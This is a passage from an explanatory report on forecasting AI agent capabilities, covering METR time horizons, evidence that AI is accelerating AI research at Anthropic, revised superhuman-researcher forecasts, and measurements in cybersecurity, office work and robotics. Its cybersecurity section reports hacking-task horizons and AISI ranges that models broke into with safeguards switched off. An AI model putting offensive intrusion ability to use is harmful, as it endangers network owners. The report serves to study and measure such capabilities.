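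The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. A 50% horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than on the trend line. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after the slowdown. If the lines do bend, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% arrives seven years late instead of two.

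Agents have already improved faster than the early part of this forecast projected. In METR's November results, the best agents had a time horizon of about one working week, well before the projected slowdown. By the paper's reasoning, a slowdown would therefore delay later milestones less, because fewer doublings would remain when it began. If growth in computing power halves at the start of 2028, and horizons double every seven months until then, a horizon of one working year is delayed from early 2030 to spring 2032. With a doubling time of 131 days, the delay is only from November 2028 to autumn 2029.

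The more important question is whether computing power is the only limit, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. They say this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI does so much research that progress keeps accelerating even on a fixed stock of chips. When they add human researchers to the model in an appendix, halving the growth of computing power cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of human researchers at OpenAI grew 1.6-fold a year, and companies could add AI researchers far more quickly.

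### One-off gains and expensive runs

Growth may also slow because companies can scale up reinforcement learning only so far. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the recent tenfold yearly growth in horizons partly to this kind of training and predicts that growth will ease in 2026 or 2027, once the training takes up a sizable share of computing power.

If a company's total computing power grows fourfold a year, and over two years the company raises reinforcement learning's share of it from 1% to 25%, the computing power for reinforcement learning grows 400-fold, or 20-fold a year. After that the share can at most quadruple, so before long the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

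In 2025, Greenblatt observed that very large increases in reinforcement learning had sped up progress only moderately. This makes the one-off gain look smaller, along with the slowdown that should follow. The slowdown hasn't shown up in the horizons so far, as the doubling time reported in November 2026 was still 3.6 months. That may be because reinforcement learning still has room to grow, or because AI's help with research has made up for the loss. METR's chart would look the same in either case until that growth or help ran out.

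Long runs may also become too expensive. METR's horizons measure what an agent can do with a generous budget, and they can lengthen partly because companies let agents spend more. Ord has argued from METR's data on cost and performance that an agent's cost per hour of human work is probably rising along with its horizon. If so, the horizon that matters to an employer, the length of task an agent can do at a sensible price, is shorter than the one METR reports.

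When Kwa and colleagues measured costs in 2025, most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would be paid for the same work, so costs could rise a lot before agents lost their advantage. If the cost per human hour rose by 30% with each doubling of the horizon, an agent that started at a tenth of the human cost would lose its whole advantage after about nine doublings. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, nine doublings would reach tasks that take a person three working years. The numbers in this example are invented, and it leaves out the falling price of running a model of any given ability. Rising costs seem more likely to delay the use of agents on very long tasks by some months than to stop the trend.

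### What METR found at Anthropic

Until this autumn, outsiders had little evidence about whether AI was already speeding up AI research. From August to October 2026, METR had people inside Anthropic to investigate this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

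METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

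When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its growth since then look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The difference matters to forecasters because, if the first explanation is right, much of the acceleration is an artefact of those low scores.

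The public can't settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could accelerate other AI developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anyone who accepts the figure of two therefore relies heavily on METR's judgment. METR has a good record of publishing its own errors, though, and it disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing.

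METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's view counts against a strict reading of the formula by Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress can't speed up unless growth in computing power does. But it doesn't show that progress would continue if growth in computing power slowed, which Anthropic has not yet experienced.

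The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that progress made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue for this view from the public models alone. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, was among those surprised.

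Horizons have not accelerated comparably so far. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in November 2025 and the best agents at about 40 hours a year later. That is 2.9 doublings, or one every four months, close to the pace since 2023. If horizons had sped up as much as Anthropic's index, they would have doubled about every two months. The comparison is loose, since the two horizon measurements come from different task suites and cover only released models, from any developer. The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits the horizons better than 1.9 does.

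### Google's steady index

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company a month earlier. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

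At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the leaders of Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

The remark and the October finding can both be true. AI could do a growing share of the research while the overall pace stays the same, if progress from other sources is getting harder. Google may also have sped up since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. A measured index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, so the most reasonable reading is that the acceleration was real at one leading company by October and not yet visible at another. Averaging the two companies would not give a good forecast of the best agents' horizons, because the trend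 follows whichever company is ahead.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

A one-time increase in pace is easy to include in a forecast because it only shortens the doubling time, but it's much harder to know whether the pace will keep rising.

Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, worked out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if overall progress has doubled. Part of that progress comes from training with more computing power, and that part has not sped up, so improvements in methods must have sped up by a factor of more than two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Those improvements need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the size of the acceleration and in AI's share of it, Cotra gets a range of four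 to nine times as much labour. Keeping up the new pace takes still more because ideas are being used up faster, and Cotra settles on about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved it by hiring any number of people. If better models keep raising the uplift, and the uplift keeps speeding up model development, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

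The estimate is very sensitive to its starting point. If the true acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation gives 1.6 to 1.8 for methods and only about 2.6 to 3.2 for labour, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The square root is also an assumption. If computing power for experiments matters more than labour, the implied increase in labour is larger, but each further increase also achieves less.

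Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is better at this work than Davidson had thought and is improving faster. Davidson considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. That would require each improvement in AI to produce enough extra research to bring about a larger improvement, without more chips.

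In Davidson's account of this loop, better models have evidently produced much more research labour, which has sped up progress without a matching increase in computing power. This refutes economists who expected an immediate bottleneck. But a bottleneck could still appear later, when labour is abundant and every researcher, human or AI, is waiting for experiments to finish. Some improvements in methods may also appear only at larger scales of training, so companies could not find them on a fixed stock of chips. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even without compounding.

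### The forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's findings that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7). That speedup is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In contrast, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%.

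The new forecasts concern a superhuman AI researcher, a stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. A company would choose such AIs with no human researchers over the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, gave a 50% chance that this milestone would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters expect it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

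| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software research uplift per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on which research tasks AI can do | Late 2027 |
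| Uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

None of these methods extrapolates the trend in time horizons. Eighteen months after AI 2027 was published, the AI 2027 team had stopped relying on task length for its main forecasts and moved to measures of how much AI speeds up research. These measures are closer to what the team wants to predict, but outsiders can't check most of them. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw heavily on data from a single company.

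The earliest date deserves particular caution because Lifland and colleagues obtained it by discarding every simulation that did not match METR's finding. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, less than 4% of simulations showed a pace that high by November. In the simulations that remain, AI tends to already choose experiments about as well as a typical human researcher, so they reach the next milestone quickly. When the forecasters also required a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the acceleration since then had been less steep than in most of the remaining simulations.

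A model that makes the present look so unlikely may have the wrong structure as well as the wrong settings. The forecasters looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and said that errors were possible but very unlikely to change the main result. That confidence seems too high while the estimate for all developers is 1.4 and horizons are still doubling about every four months. If the acceleration is compounding, it should be visible in the next few horizons. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach a working month by the end of March 2027 if it doubled every two months, and in August if it kept to the pace since 2023.

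## Measurements in other kinds of work

These forecasts rely mainly on horizons measured on software tasks, but most people do other work. The software trend can be useful to a nurse or an accountant only if agents improve similarly at nursing or accounting. It can still be useful if agents have shorter horizons in those fields but the same doubling time, because those fields then lag software by a fixed number of months.

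### METR's comparison across fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares trends on nine existing benchmarks, which range from science questions to web browsing and self-driving. METR chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take humans and find published scores for many leading models.

Most of these scores are a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which isn't enough to fit both the level and the slope of a success curve. METR therefore assumed the average slope from its own tasks, on which the log-odds of success fall by about 0.6 with each doubling of length, and found the horizon that would produce the published percentage. When METR tried this method on its own tasks, the horizons were usually within 25% of the original ones and always within a factor of two. Where a benchmark had separate scores for easy and hard tasks, METR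 could estimate the slope too.

The figures for how long people took were rougher. Thomas Kwa worked through 28 problems to get times for a mathematics benchmark. For a set of programming problems, Kwa used the approximate times that similar problems had taken during preparation for job interviews. METR warned that any single benchmark's result was noisy.

Science questions, mathematics contests and programming formed a cluster, with horizons of 50 to 200 minutes that doubled every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of this cluster, so software did not stand out among tasks that a model can do by reading and writing text.

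In March 2025, agents that worked through a computer's screen or browsed web pages had horizons about 50 times shorter than the cluster's, though their horizons were growing about as fast. That gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple jobs on a computer screen, people took a median of about 112 seconds per task and completed about 73% of the tasks, while the best systems of the time completed just over 40%. OSWorld's creators had found misplaced mouse clicks in more than three quarters of the failures they sampled. Developers might fix such a narrow weakness quickly, but METR doubted that it explained everything, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the web page as text.

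Driving improved much more slowly. METR took data on how far Tesla's self-driving software went before a person took over, and converted the distance into driving time. The resulting horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that pace a horizon grows eightfold in five years, while at four months per doubling it grows about 33,000-fold. However, the figure covers only Tesla. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo did not publish the necessary data.

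METR did not calculate a horizon for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores would put its horizon above 1,000 minutes. But a question about an hour-long film may take no more steps to answer than one about a short clip, so a video's length is a poor guide to difficulty. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, the log-odds of success fell by less than 0.25 per doubling of length.

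METR found no field in which time horizons were clearly growing more slowly than exponentially. It thought that even fields with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. But its choice of benchmarks favours this conclusion, because people may build benchmarks mostly in fields where they expect progress soon. The benchmarks also leave out most of the key skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

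The comparison's newest models date from the first half of 2025, so its figures for computer use and driving do not describe current agents. Researchers have since published measurements in cybersecurity, machine learning and a wide range of text-based work.

### Cybersecurity

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five collections of hacking tasks, using estimates of how long each task would take an expert. Horizons doubled about every five months, and the best models of July 2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes.

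*Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) describes a later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation. Ten security professionals helped set the times for 291 tasks. The 50% horizon was 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The doubling time was 9.8 months measured from 2019 and 5.7 months measured from 2024.

Going from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings. If the two studies belonged on one trend line, each doubling would have taken less than two months, far faster than either study found on its own tasks. The difference must come partly from the choice of tasks and the time estimates, so a forecaster should take the growth rate from a single study rather than from a comparison of two.

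The horizon also depends on how much text the agent may process, which researchers count in tokens (pieces of words). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the model's limit from two million tokens to ten million. At 5.7 months per doubling, an increase of that size would take ten months.

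*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports 80% horizons for tasks that require agents to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

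In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, and leaving out any single model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. But AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. As with METR's older suite, the tasks were enough to show that the new models were better, but not to measure by how much.

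AISI builds cyber ranges to test stronger agents. These are simulated networks that an agent has to break into through a long series of steps. AISI's newest result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), reports that both models broke into its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier ranges, and AISI did not plant any route into it. But nobody was defending the network, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The result can't extend the trend line either, because AISI doesn't use its ranges to estimate horizons.

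The cybersecurity results therefore support the software trend, but cybersecurity is closely related to software, and METR's own suite partly covers it. By AISI's calculation, METR's 80% horizons doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period, which suggests that similar skills improve at similar rates. This is little help in predicting how fast agents will improve at less similar work, such as managing a hospital ward.

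### Horizons without timed people

New fields would be much easier to study without having to time people. Language models could guess the times instead. *WeirdML Time Horizons* does this for 17 unusual machine learning problems, such as recognising a shape from scattered points. Four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher working without AI help would need to reach each of five scores on each problem.

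On these estimates, the 50% horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. The benchmark's creator had also guessed times for three of the problems before seeing the models' estimates. These guesses were a third of the models' for the easiest score and an eighth for the hardest. Adjusting all the times to match lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, because it shortens hard tasks more than easy ones. Neither set of guesses is based on measured human times.

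The results also show a problem that better guesses might not solve. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the creator used only the high scores than with only the low ones. A person might take as long to come up with one clever idea that earns a high score as to write a lot of routine code that earns a modest one, but AI has a much larger advantage at writing the routine code.

*BRIDGE* (2026) infers each task's difficulty from how well models do on it, then converts that difficulty into an estimated human time. By this method, 50% horizons double about every six months. It could extend a trend to tasks that nobody has timed, without the expense of timing people. But it assumes a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for AI, so it cannot test whether that relation holds in a new field.

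### Ratings from workers in hundreds of occupations

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, covered a much wider range of work. It started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 selected the 63% of the catalogue's 18,786 tasks on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. This removed purely physical tasks but kept written tasks in jobs such as repair and construction.

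GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of the tasks, each about 150 words with all the necessary information. The researchers gave these to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, which answered in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than an average worker's. The July 2026 version has 60,845 ratings of answers to 6,648 tasks, half of which take people more than 2.75 hours.

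Across all models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient (a rating of 7 or more), 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The share of sufficient answers ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair.

Success fell slowly as tasks got longer. For a task ten times as long, the log-odds of success were only 0.27 lower, which takes a 60% success rate down to about 53%. In about half of the job families, length had no statistically clear effect. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to Kwa and colleagues' data, the log-odds fell by 1.08 for the same tenfold increase, and leaving out the shortest tasks hardly changed this.

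The slope was almost the same in the survey's computing and mathematical jobs as in the whole sample, with the log-odds falling by 0.29 per tenfold increase in length, so looking beyond software does not fully explain why it is shallow. The kind of test probably matters more. An agent on METR's tasks has to take many steps that depend on each other, and a single bug can make an automatic check fail. A model in the MIT survey wrote one answer, which a reader could accept despite a flaw. Mertens and colleagues also point out that their tasks often have many acceptable solutions.

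The researchers considered whether errors in the workers' time estimates could have flattened the curve. To hide a slope as steep as METR's, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which is implausible. A more serious concern is that the format may have made long tasks too easy. The models could not open files, use software or consult anyone. If a task takes a person a week, a 700-word answer may cover only the writing-up, and a reader can't easily tell whether the analysis behind it is sound. The survey is good evidence about written answers to self-contained questions but weaker evidence about week-long projects.

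### Why the slope matters

A steep success curve implies that AI takes over one class of tasks after another, while a shallow one implies that it improves slowly on everything. Suppose agents in two fields both have a 50% horizon of one hour today, and both horizons grow tenfold a year. In the first field, the log-odds of success fall by 2.0 for each tenfold increase in task length, which is METR's average of 0.6 per doubling. In the second, they fall by 0.27, as in the MIT survey.

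| Task length | Steep: now | Steep: in 1 year | Steep: in 2 years | Shallow: now | Shallow: in 1 year | Shallow: in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 88% | 98% | Over 99% | 57% | 63% | 69% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 88% | 98% | 50% | 57% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 12% | 50% | 88% | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| 100 hours | 2% | 12% | 50% | 37% | 43% | 50% |

In the steep field, the agent's success rate on ten-hour tasks rises from one in eight to seven in eight in two years, so people whose work consists of such tasks see a sudden change. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. In the shallow field, which they call a rising tide, the agent's success rate on every kind of task rises by six or seven percentage points a year. No group of workers sees a sudden change, but none can avoid the effect by moving to longer tasks.

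The two agents have the same doubling time, so doubling times from fields with different slopes are not comparable. The MIT data give a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's latest 3.6, yet success rates rose much more slowly. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in spring 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. In log-odds, that is about 0.35 a year, compared with 2.0 for the steep field in the table.

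A shallow curve also makes the horizon very unstable. Clark reports that in the first version of the MIT study, from April, models in spring 2024 had a 50% success rate on tasks of three to four hours. The July figures imply about 58% at that length. This modest difference lengthens the 50% horizon more than tenfold, to roughly 48 hours. By METR's own rule for leaving out benchmarks, the survey should not have a horizon, since a fall of 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length is only 0.08 per doubling. Mertens and colleagues likewise prefer to measure progress by success rates.

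They project those rates by extending the rise in the log-odds of success. If the log-odds rise by 0.35 a year, a 57% success rate in mid-2024 would become about 91% by mid-2030. They project that by 2030 models will give minimally sufficient answers 88% to 97% of the time on most tasks like those in the survey, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for answers that match an average worker's quality and 78% to 91% for answers that are better than average. Near-perfect success at average-worker quality could come by 2035.

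Mertens and colleagues regard these dates as the early end of the likely range, because growth in computing power may slow. Their newest model dates from August 2025, though, so the data can't show whether progress in 2026 has been faster than projected. Choosing a different curve changed the results little. A larger source of error is that each model in the survey received all the information it needed. At work, someone first has to collect that information, and the projection doesn't account for that work.

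### What a field needs for the trend to carry over

Three advantages of software help explain why agents improved at it so quickly. It is easy to practice, because a company can run thousands of copies of a programming task and restart each one instantly. A computer can check the result, which suits reinforcement learning. The work is also already digital, so an agent can receive the same information and use the same tools as a programmer.

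How easily a task can be checked seems especially important. Redwood Research forecast that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The forecast for 90% success was only hours or days. If that is right, two software tasks can differ more from each other than some software tasks differ from work in other fields.

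These conditions fit the measurements fairly well. Mathematics contests and hacking exercises meet all three, and their horizons grew about as fast as those in software. Much office work is digital but has no automatic check, which may be one reason success rates in the MIT survey rose slowly. Computer use is a partial exception. It is digital and many of its tasks are easy to check, but it lagged far behind in 2025. The conditions may therefore predict how fast agents improve in a field better than they predict how capable agents already are.

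Physical work lacks most of these advantages. A robot practises in real time, can break things, and may need a person to put everything back before the next attempt. At one minute per attempt, 10,000 attempts would take a single robot about a week of continuous work. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) adds the difficulties of limited reaction time and surroundings that change unexpectedly. Checking results is also harder, because a robot's grasping program may report success while the cup is still on the shelf. The agent therefore has to look again before it takes the next step.

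General models have recently made fast progress in robotics too. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, general models had matched or beaten specially trained robot controllers on many benchmarks. In an early evaluation, Astra did so without training on the specific tasks. This suggests that some of what models learn from digital work carries over to physical work without millions of practice attempts. The studies gave the models different background knowledge and allowed them different numbers of actions, so their results are hard to compare, and none of the results is a time horizon.

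Engineers are also trying to give robots the kind of practice that software agents get. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, a system that uses coding agents to supervise physical robots. One part automatically resets the scene and checks the result, and another runs attempts on several robots at once. The coding agents then read the logs and rewrite the training programs to correct errors. Clark calls the current examples "suggestive at best". If such systems become reliable, practice would need far less human labour, but each attempt would still take as long as the robot needs to move.

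## Work graded by people instead of automatic tests

An agent succeeds at one of METR's software tasks when its result passes an automatic test. At work, the result also has to satisfy the person who asked for it, who may care about things no test covers, such as whether colleagues can understand the code. Researchers have therefore had people grade agents' work. Most of this research is on software, where researchers can compare people's grades with automatic scores for the same work.

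### Messiness in METR's first suite

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues first looked for signs of the problem in their own tasks. They listed 16 "messiness factors" that make real work harder than a benchmark, such as a limited resource, a novel situation, or an environment that changes while the agent is working. They then scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task from 0 to 16 by counting the factors present.

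Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Each additional messiness factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues got a similar impression from the failed runs they read, in which agents struggled when they had no feedback on whether they were on the right track, or when they had to find information that the task did not supply.

Agents improved at about the same rate on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, though, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If that holds for ordinary work, messiness delays when agents can do it but doesn't change how fast they improve.

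However, even the messier tasks were less messy than most jobs, and a computer scored every task. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 factors and none had more than 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. At 8 points per factor, a task with 12 factors would fall about 70 points below the average task, which would leave most agents with no chance. The relationship is unlikely to stay linear that far, so these ratings can't be used to predict success on very messy work.

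### Code that passes its tests

Open-source software offers a stricter check. Anyone can propose a patch, which is a change to a project's code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the program.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared automatic tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, wrote patches that passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR then checked some of the patches by hand for several kinds of fault and counted a patch as complete only if it had none. No patch it reviewed could be merged as it was. The code often did its main job but lacked adequate tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written.

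Only four of the reviewed patches had passed the automatic tests. Even if half of all such patches were good enough to merge, all four would be unfit to merge by chance about one time in sixteen. The result was therefore good evidence that automatic scores were too high, but poor evidence of by how much.

Grading the whole result is strict because the work must meet every requirement. If a patch has five independent requirements and an agent meets each of them 80% of the time, it meets all five only 33% of the time. A rejected patch may still be useful, since a programmer can add a missing test or fix the formatting much faster than they could write the patch from scratch.

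METR ran a larger study in March 2026, using patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that four experienced developers reviewed 296 of them. METR (2026) asked these maintainers to accept each patch or request changes, as if it had been submitted to their project. When they requested changes, they also said whether the main reason was that the patch didn't do its job, broke other code, or was of poor quality.

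Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests. Reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, many of them because they didn't fix the underlying problem rather than because of style.

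The human comparison makes these figures fairer but adds some uncertainty. It uses only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and an adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The maintainers also judged only first attempts. In an ordinary project, the contributor revises the patch when a maintainer requests changes. An agent that received the same comments might do much better, although each round would take more of the maintainer's time.

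A fall in the success rate from 50% to 26% lowers the log-odds by about 1.05. At METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling, that equals shortening the agent's horizon by 1.7 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, agents would take a little over seven months to make up the difference.

Some of the 24 points may come from faults in this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) says that flawed tests and leaks into training data had made it a poor measure of the best models. Leaks raise automatic scores without making the models better at new problems. But flawed tests can lower scores, for example by requiring one particular solution and rejecting others that work.

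Another approach is to write the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours preparing tasks. For each task, a maintainer of the project wrote criteria in six areas, including whether the code behaves correctly and whether it breaks anything that used to work. The preparation took at least 800 hours of expert work, but the criteria can be reused for every new model. The criteria can't catch a fault that the maintainer didn't foresee, though a person reading the code might notice it.

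Part of the gap may also come from comparing agents on real projects with people who know the code well. In a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues on real repairs from METR's own code, agents did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from an outside contractor's times.

### Trials of developers using AI

METR (2025) also ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI saves experienced programmers time. Open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed on only some tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, an uplift of about 0.84, yet they believed it was making them faster. Their mistake is a reason to be careful with forecasts based on what employees say about their own uplift.

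By February 2026, results from a METR follow-up suggested that newer models were speeding developers up. But the study's design no longer worked well. Some developers stayed out of the trial, or kept tasks out of it, because they expected AI to help, so the study probably underestimated the speedup. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone supervises three tasks for an hour, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or twenty minutes.

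These trials provide only indirect evidence about what agents can do alone, because an agent can be much better at helping people than at working alone, or the reverse. For example, an agent that always leaves a person 20 minutes of work on a one-hour task saves 40 minutes each time, although its success rate on its own is zero. An agent that completes many tasks on its own can still waste people's time if its results take long to check.

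The change from a slowdown to a speedup within about a year shows that progress reached real projects. It doesn't give a doubling time, because the speedup also depends on how well developers choose what to delegate and how fast they can check the results.

### Tasks that need judgment

Agents also have trouble when they must decide what counts as a good result as part of the work. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misunderstood subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

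METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, based on observations from September, found a similar split. METR considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it did very well at a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. The contest is timed, which gives an agent feedback that open-ended projects lack. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

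The results Kinniment and colleagues published in November include two tests of judgment. In one, the evaluation-design task, METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful. Yet Newsroom America and Faisal both report that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These statements are compatible only if a design can reach METR's bar without being one METR would use. On that reading, agents have improved a good deal at designing evaluations but haven't yet produced one worth running.

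It would help to know how often METR's researchers reject each other's evaluation designs. The maintainers in the SWE-bench study rejected almost a third of the human patches they reviewed, even though every one had been good enough for a real project. If most human proposals for new evaluations are useless too, a 100% failure rate for AI proposals means less than it seems to.

In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a test of this kind in September, when one of the five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Once the ratings exist, such a test is easy to repeat for each new model. But a model that disagrees with the ratings is not always wrong, since philosophers often disagree about whether an argument is good.

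Neither test gives a time horizon, and METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects it will remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to verify. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

### Freelance projects

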